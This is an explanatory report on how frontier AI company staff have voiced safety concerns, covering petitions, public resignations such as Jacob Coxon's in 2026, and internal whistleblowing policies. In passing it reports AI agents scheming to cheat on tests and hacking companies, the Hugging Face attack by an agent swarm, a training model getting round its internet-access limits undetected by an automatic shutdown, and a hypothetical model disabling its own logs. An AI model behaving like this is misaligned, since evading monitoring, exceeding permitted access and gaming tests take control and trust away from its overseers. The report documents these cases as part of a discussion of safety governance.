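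Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter on military AI, urging their companies to refuse Pentagon demands about mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, which is about a tenth of the number who had signed the 2018 letter.

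### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them.

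The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, as did Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reported that some of the industry figures had to be convinced to express their concerns publicly. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

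Two months earlier, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had signed a much more demanding letter, which called for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of AI systems (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed that letter. The May statement committed them to nothing in particular, which is probably one reason all three could sign it.

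Governments acted in the months after the statement. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and in November Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT's sudden success had already put AI on governments' agendas, and the White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in early May, before the statement appeared, so these actions are weak evidence of its influence. The statement may well have made it easier for officials to mention extinction without sounding foolish, a smaller effect that is much harder to measure.

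### The Right to Warn letter

Most of the people behind the letter of 4 June 2024 were current or former OpenAI staff. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out weeks after the exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements. Its 13 signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account. They called on companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat printed in full:

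1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
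4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding because it would sometimes protect leaking. The signatories limited it by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

Seven signatories gave their names and six remained anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at one of the companies. The list supports the letter's claim that people feared retaliation, though people can have other reasons for staying anonymous.

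OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate is important. It pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company hotline meets only part of the second principle, because the signatories also wanted a way to reach regulators and an independent body. OpenAI had begun to meet the first principle in May, when it dropped its non-disparagement terms, so the letter cannot have caused that change.

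The letter's influence on legislation is more plausible. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, whereas many AI risks were not yet regulated. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers. But the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which partly prompted the letter, had already given legislators a reason to act.

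### The letter on SB 1047

Employees went further in September 2024, when more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain or enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought companies could reasonably test for and guard against such harms, which the bill would have required.

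OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees who signed the letter were contradicting them over a decision due within weeks. Employees did not oppose their own companies' lobbying as directly in any of the other letters about AI risk.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has lighter requirements and concentrates on transparency. The employees may have helped keep attention on the issue, but the expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto is a more obvious explanation for the new law, which followed the report's approach closely.

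### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement about AI that does AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and governance that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

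The number of signatures grew to 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026) gave a count of 1,324 by 2 August. Fortune (2026) put it at more than 1,300 on 9 September, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put it at roughly 1,400 that month.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from launch day, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Just under a quarter were anonymous, compared with almost half for the 2024 Right to Warn letter. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed, many of them by name, whereas no current OpenAI employee had signed the 2024 letter by name. But the 2024 signatories were accusing their employers, while the 2026 signatories were asking the government for something their employers liked.

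Many senior people signed:

- **Anthropic:** Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah
- **OpenAI:** chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
- **Google:** Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon
- **Meta:** chief scientist Shengjia Zhao

Altman did not sign, and neither, it seems, did Hassabis. But on 29 July Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The lack of his signature is therefore only weak evidence that he disagreed.

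OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor noted.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask's comparison of the first evening's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The threshold model would predict this ranking if a chief executive's signature makes it safer to sign, but the ranking could also arise because Anthropic hires more worried people. The 96% who had not signed by then may have disagreed,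 been afraid to sign or never seen the petition. The signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, so not all of them had seen evidence at work that AI is dangerous.

### Asking for a brake

The organisers asked for the ability to slow down, which brought in people who would have refused to sign a call for a slowdown. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the governance tools would not become excessive. Both signed alongside Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, who fears an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes able to create ever better AI, and compared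 it to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Thezvi thinks it also helped that the organisers avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat of extinction.

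The 2023 survey suggests why a bolder request might have failed. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Although the survey covered a much wider group than company staff and took place three years before the petition, it suggests that researchers agree far more on preparing for danger than on slowing down.

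In the threshold model, many people need fewer colleagues to join them when a letter's wording is softer, so the letter can spread further. But readers learn less from each signature, because they cannot tell from the list alone whether a signatory shares Gao's fears or Sawyer's doubts. Journalists can also misread the signatories' position. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* incorrectly reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

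### Did the petition change anything?

Both companies that endorsed the petition had taken much the same position seven weeks earlier. In early June Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, and Clark complained that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Philstar, 2026). Days later Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The petition therefore did not change the companies' public position on slowing down, but it may have made that position harder to abandon, since so many of their own staff had now endorsed the idea.

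The petition also came a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the petition's influence is hard to separate from the attack's. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They called the recent run of incidents, in which AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked companies, a "warning shot". By mid-September the largest companies had publicly endorsed a slower pace, but a resignation had caused an uproar only days before.

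Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the agreement between bitter rivals "striking". His praise carries some weight because his watchdog group often attacks these companies. But he was praising the consensus, and no public evidence shows that any company slowed down because of the petition.

Critics argue that executives sign such letters because the broad wording commits them to nothing. Futurism mocked Altman in 2023 for warning of extinction while probably doing more than anyone else alive to bring advanced AI into existence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists his signature alongside his 2025 testimony against requiring government approval. The criticism also applies to the proposals of June 2026. Anthropic would support a suspension only if no competitor used it to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of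 AI dangers* (2026) says this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet anytime soon.

Defenders of the letters can reply that executives are not hypocrites for continuing to build if they think slowing down alone would only help a less careful rival. On that view, they sign to make a joint slowdown possible later. Critics can also cite a signature against a company, as the Midas Project did with Altman's after OpenAI's lawyers mocked Stuart Russell.

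The reply is fair, but it makes the signatories' sincerity very hard to test. In 2018, Google's staff could see whether the company renewed its Maven contract or let it lapse. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* addressed their request to the US government, so a company that ignores it breaks no promise. Part of Schulman's comment is easier to test, because he also wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

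## What public resignations change

Employees give up more by resigning in protest than by signing a petition. Signers keep their jobs, and the companies that endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* had little reason to punish anyone for signing it. The economist Albert Hirschman compared the two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), calling leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting from within "voice".

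An AI researcher who resigns can criticise her former employer without risking her salary, and listeners have less reason to think she is protecting her pay. She still has to keep the company's secrets. She also loses her access to test results and her say in the company's decisions. Her knowledge soon goes out of date because new models appear every few months.

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. In a team of ten researchers who rate the danger of their work from 1 to 10, with one person at each number, the average rating is 5.5. If the three most worried resign, the average falls to 4, although nobody has changed their mind.

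He also pointed out that people cannot always escape a problem by leaving. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in just as much danger after she resigns, so she has a reason to object publicly when she leaves, which combines exit with voice.

### What earlier resignations disclosed

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that general AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought, and he has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. He disclosed his beliefs, not anything Google had done.

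Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team until both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders and had reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He gave his opinion that safety had lost out to products, but he also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, which reporters could check. Fortune later found that the team never received the 20% share of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

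His exit also shows what Hirschman was worried about. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team when Leike left, and by August, Fortune had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Gizmodo has also remarked on how often OpenAI loses the people who lead its safety work.

The resignations of early 2026 revealed less. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in February that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. That week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over ChatGPT's adverts, which were already public knowledge. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she predicted OpenAI would abandon its promise to keep adverts from influencing the chatbot's answers.

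Caitlin Kalinowski left her robotics job at OpenAI in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, 2026). This was at least a claim about how OpenAI made a decision. The company replied that its agreement made clear it would allow neither use.

### Jacob Coxon's post

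Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nolan dates his resignation post to Monday 7 September 2026, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) dates it to "late Tuesday", and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) to Tuesday.

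The post did go up on Tuesday, 8 September, at 5:04 p.m. in California. Joe Benton, a former colleague of Coxon's, linked to it in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), and the link includes the number that the social network X gave the post, which encodes the time it went up.

Coxon made different complaints about the two companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen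 Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid that it would.

In the industry's most famous resignation, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This claim about his colleagues' beliefs was the one others could most easily check. He revealed no incident, test result or broken promise.

Those colleagues quickly confirmed it. Going by the numbers on their posts, Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon, and Samuel Marks followed at 11:18 that night. Hubinger gave his own odds of extinction and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making an AI far smarter than people pursue the goals people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one. Outsiders learn more from this than from his odds, because he leads the company's alignment science and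 would know if a plan existed. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

An Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times. Isaac and Conger note in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that New York Times reporters saw the chat, so the message is better evidence of the mood inside Anthropic than Coxon's word alone.

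Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares vest after six, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI too. This is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but not that he was right.

### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He is well placed to judge this at Anthropic, but nobody seems to have published a survey testing it.

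The July petition partly supports Marks's claim, because many senior people signed it. But a signature shows that someone wants tools for slowing down, not how frightened they are, and senior people risk less by signing. Many of Anthropic's most senior people founded the company or joined early because they were worried about AI, so the claim could be true of Anthropic but not of Meta.

### From staff chats to chief executives

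On Wednesday 9 September Coxon gave interviews, and OpenAI called for stronger outside oversight of AI. On Thursday Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments.

Altman had by then told his staff that OpenAI was open to a slowdown but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. People who attended the discussion said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were recognised safety standards for the industry.

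Staff at other companies also spoke up that week. Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and on Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, published his essay the same day. He described many of his former colleagues as "terrified" of the systems they were building, and vouched that Hubinger, his former manager, was sincere about his estimate.

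In an essay published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

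He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
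2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei was also careful to say that pacing did not mean halting training.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis also backed the effort. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not back it and called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", though he also said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

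Coxon's resignation probably had less influence on what the chief executives said than on when they said it and how many people listened. Amodei published four days after Coxon, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been in talks for weeks, and both of Amodei's reasons date from the summer.

### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by 9 September. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about 1 million in its first 48 hours. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so these figures don't show how many people read each one, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

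Four explanations seem plausible: the Hugging Face attack had frightened people, the July petition had prepared them, Coxon's colleagues backed him, and two companies about to sell shares were attracting attention. Lichtenberg adds public anger about data centres. Polls show that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The petition helps test the other explanations because it came out six weeks before Coxon's post, in similar conditions.

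| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Petition, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent major AI incident | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Senior serving staff agreed by name | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to sell shares | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority against local data centres | No | Just turning | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable political reaction | No | No | No | Yes |

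The petition had all four advantages and more famous signatories, yet Lichtenberg judges that it provoked nothing like the same political response. Those advantages may have helped Coxon, but they were not enough by themselves.

The petition asked for "technical and governance tools", while Coxon wrote plainly that his employer was gambling with people's lives. He had also just given up his job and a lot of money, which makes a better story than a list of names. His colleagues' support may have mattered more than the signatures because the signatories endorsed a cautious request to the government, whereas Hubinger and Marks agreed with a critic of their own company on the night he resigned. Their support made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss him as a disgruntled junior employee.

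The petition may have contributed indirectly, because Hubinger and Marks had seen from it how many colleagues were willing to be named. The share offerings look like the weakest explanation, because Coxon's post was about extinction rather than Anthropic's valuation, though they did give financial journalists a reason to cover the story.

Chance may also have played a large part in how many people Coxon reached. Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A few early reposts by large accounts can start one. Lichtenberg points out that cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. Because a cascade can depend on a few early reposts, his success is also a poor guide for the next person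 who resigns.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch. In early October he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit because the company's culture was broken. He opened the essay by admitting that resignation essays had become "something of a cliché". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay at length.

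Robinson objected to an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they came up. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, and not to build significantly more capable systems until new science could ensure that models behave safely when nobody is monitoring them.

Robinson's main new example was a model in training that had got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, which it should have done, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). OpenAI had already made this account public itself, and Robinson added the judgement of someone who had helped decide what the public reports said.

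OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, pausing training or holding models back when necessary, and expanding outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. These measures are worthwhile, but Robinson was criticizing the attitude behind them. The failed shutdown supports his criticism, because a careful company would want to know that its automatic shutdown worked before needing it.

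He also had regrets about leaving. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

### The case for leaving and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, wants more people to follow Robinson. On 8 October he addressed an open letter to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

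He argues partly from his own experience. For years, he writes, he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, and he suspects that others are now doing the same. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and concentrate on trying to make their own small part of it safe.

Bengio concedes that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer AI, and his letter is partly a recruitment appeal. LawZero had just won more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, so he could offer jobs to people who quit. He has since repeated the appeal in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, after Anthropic's listing had made many of its employees rich.

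Mishkin's Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is more open to people staying at AI companies. When she announced it, she acknowledged that they might be asking whether to leave, and urged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

Leading researchers have a lot of leverage. The best are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, agrees that companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. He wants people to object loudly from inside and, sometimes, to quit and speak up.

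Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that employees organise to use this leverage. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. Staff at rival companies might also be able to make agreements that their employers can't. For example, if Altman told OpenAI researchers to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, they could ask Anthropic's researchers to refuse as well. This example may be only borderline legal, according to the post. The law also excludes supervisors, who probably include many of the most influential employees.

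The best evidence that employees can influence a company by staying comes from OpenAI's political activity. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages about the dispute. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring this about. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed OpenAI's policy positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a public backlash, so staff may be claiming too much of the credit.

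These changes affect what OpenAI funds and supports, not what it trains. Leverage also has limits, as OpenAI showed when it dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October.

The effect of a resignation may depend on the person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slowed Anthropic somewhat. When someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour leaves, the company may lose a check on how fast it develops them. Bengio would reply that the check does not work well enough to justify staying. Benton partly avoided the choice between staying and leaving by moving to METR, which examines AI companies from outside but with access to non-public information. Few people can do the same, because outside evaluators have far fewer jobs than the companies do.

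Employees can also threaten to quit before they do, and Hirschman thought that voice worked best when the threat of exit was credible. Astral Codex Ten advises employees who are about to quit to consider first whether threatening to quit could get them what they want. It recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers legal advice.

### What had changed by early December

Before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated what their models had done during tests. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable released model. In late September it scrapped a different model, Astra 6.1. An article in Transformer said the decision was good but should not have been OpenAI's to make. No company has shown publicly that its overall pace has slowed since September.

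The clearest policy change is that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI agreed terms with four evaluators. The two companies and Google also began setting up a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Coxon's resignation may have sped up these plans, but the Hugging Face attack gave the companies a more direct reason for them.

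Lawmakers reacted quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Senator Josh Hawley wanted investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on 16 September that she would invite the largest AI companies to talks about pacing. Around the end of the month, Altman, Amodei and Bengio addressed the UN Security Council.

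Few binding commitments or laws have followed the September warnings. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Congress does not appear to have passed any law in response to the warnings.

In his essay, Amodei supported pacing enforced by governments, or even a full pause. But according to Wiblin, Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill, since leaked, that would make a pause very hard to impose. The Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a federal court that a catastrophe was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and any order to stop training would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring companies to report safety incidents.

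## How concerns are reported inside companies

An employee who is worried about a model can also use an internal channel, such as a hotline or a named officer who takes reports. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be the only frontier AI companies that have published their rules for these channels.

### One concern at OpenAI

Suppose the tester in the earlier invented example, whose model switched off its logs, works at OpenAI. Her manager has recorded the behavior as a bug to fix before launch, but she thinks the company shouldn't launch the model at all.

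OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January 2026, uses "AI safety concern" to cover any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Employees don't have to show that anyone broke a law. OpenAI would like them to start with ordinary discussion at work. It also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith and after real debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

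If discussion fails, an OpenAI employee can go to the Compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance runs. The hotline takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning her name. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify her. But if only four people saw the relevant logs, her manager may well guess who reported the problem.

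Compliance then consults experts on the subject. They check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, rather than whether the model is safe. They may conclude that it was a business decision and that the right people were involved, or they may pass the concern to senior leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

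She would get a stricter procedure if she accused her manager of deliberately breaking one of OpenAI's safety policies, because that counts as misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI does | Gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule | Reviews whether the right people decided on enough information |
| First reply | Within 2 business days, as a target | No deadline |
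| News of progress | Normally within 30 days | A message when the review ends |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | Possible in some cases, after 30 to 45 days | None promised |

OpenAI has a reason for the difference. Whether to launch a model is often a matter of judgement, with no culprit for an investigator to find. Still, the tester could be waiting for an answer when the model comes out, while someone who reports a colleague's false expenses can expect one within days.

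The employee has a harder problem if a top executive ordered the launch, because OpenAI offers no separate route for complaints about senior management. In misconduct cases, Compliance checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report, and it may tell the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. The employee has no right to have the committee involved or to appeal. She can report to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. Only the appendix for the European Union mentions protection for going public, such as by talking to journalists, and only in limited circumstances.

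The same policy lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, but does not name the approved ones. This written rule is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, after they had used Signal.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, had criticised the three-page 2024 version of OpenAI's policy and discussed it with the company's leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new 13-page version at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and calls it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives. It also doubts that the promise of no retaliation gives employees any enforceable protection beyond existing law, since US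 technology companies can generally dismiss staff at will.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's published policy is much narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. The tester would have to argue that the logging problem breached the framework, which is harder than meeting OpenAI's test, though she could check her argument against a public document.

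When Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the co-founder then responsible for the framework, and reports about Kaplan went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Employees with a complaint about the company's top leaders would therefore have had to report it to one of those leaders.

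AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its rules without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise is a little generous, because a California law requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel took effect weeks later. But the law did not require Anthropic to publish its rules, and the company also promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews.

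Google has a public Code of Conduct that lists ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation, but no public whistleblowing policy for DeepMind. Meta shares its policy only with the people it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Meta is also developing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk, which would go to its Chief AI Officer, among others. xAI has published almost nothing about its whistleblowing policy. In 2025 it told the institute that the policy covered violations of law, but it did not tick the boxes for breaches of its own safety framework or for other credible safety concerns.

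### What the scores measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, scores these policies as part of a regular index. It rates 29 items from 0 to 10, based on international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions for AI. The items fall into five groups:

- reporting channels and who may use them
- protection from retaliation
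- investigations
- oversight of the system itself
- provisions specific to AI safety

The overall score is the average of the five group averages, so each of the four AI items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels. The institute gives 0 where it finds no information, so a company with a good but secret policy can score as badly as one with no policy.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
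|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave 8.35 to ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems.

Google's score more than tripled in five months, though its policy probably did not improve that much. Scores also depend on what companies tell the institute. Meta answered the questionnaire for the 2026 edition but not for the December 2025 one, and its average for the AI items rose from 0 to 8, even though it described the relevant procedure as still under development.

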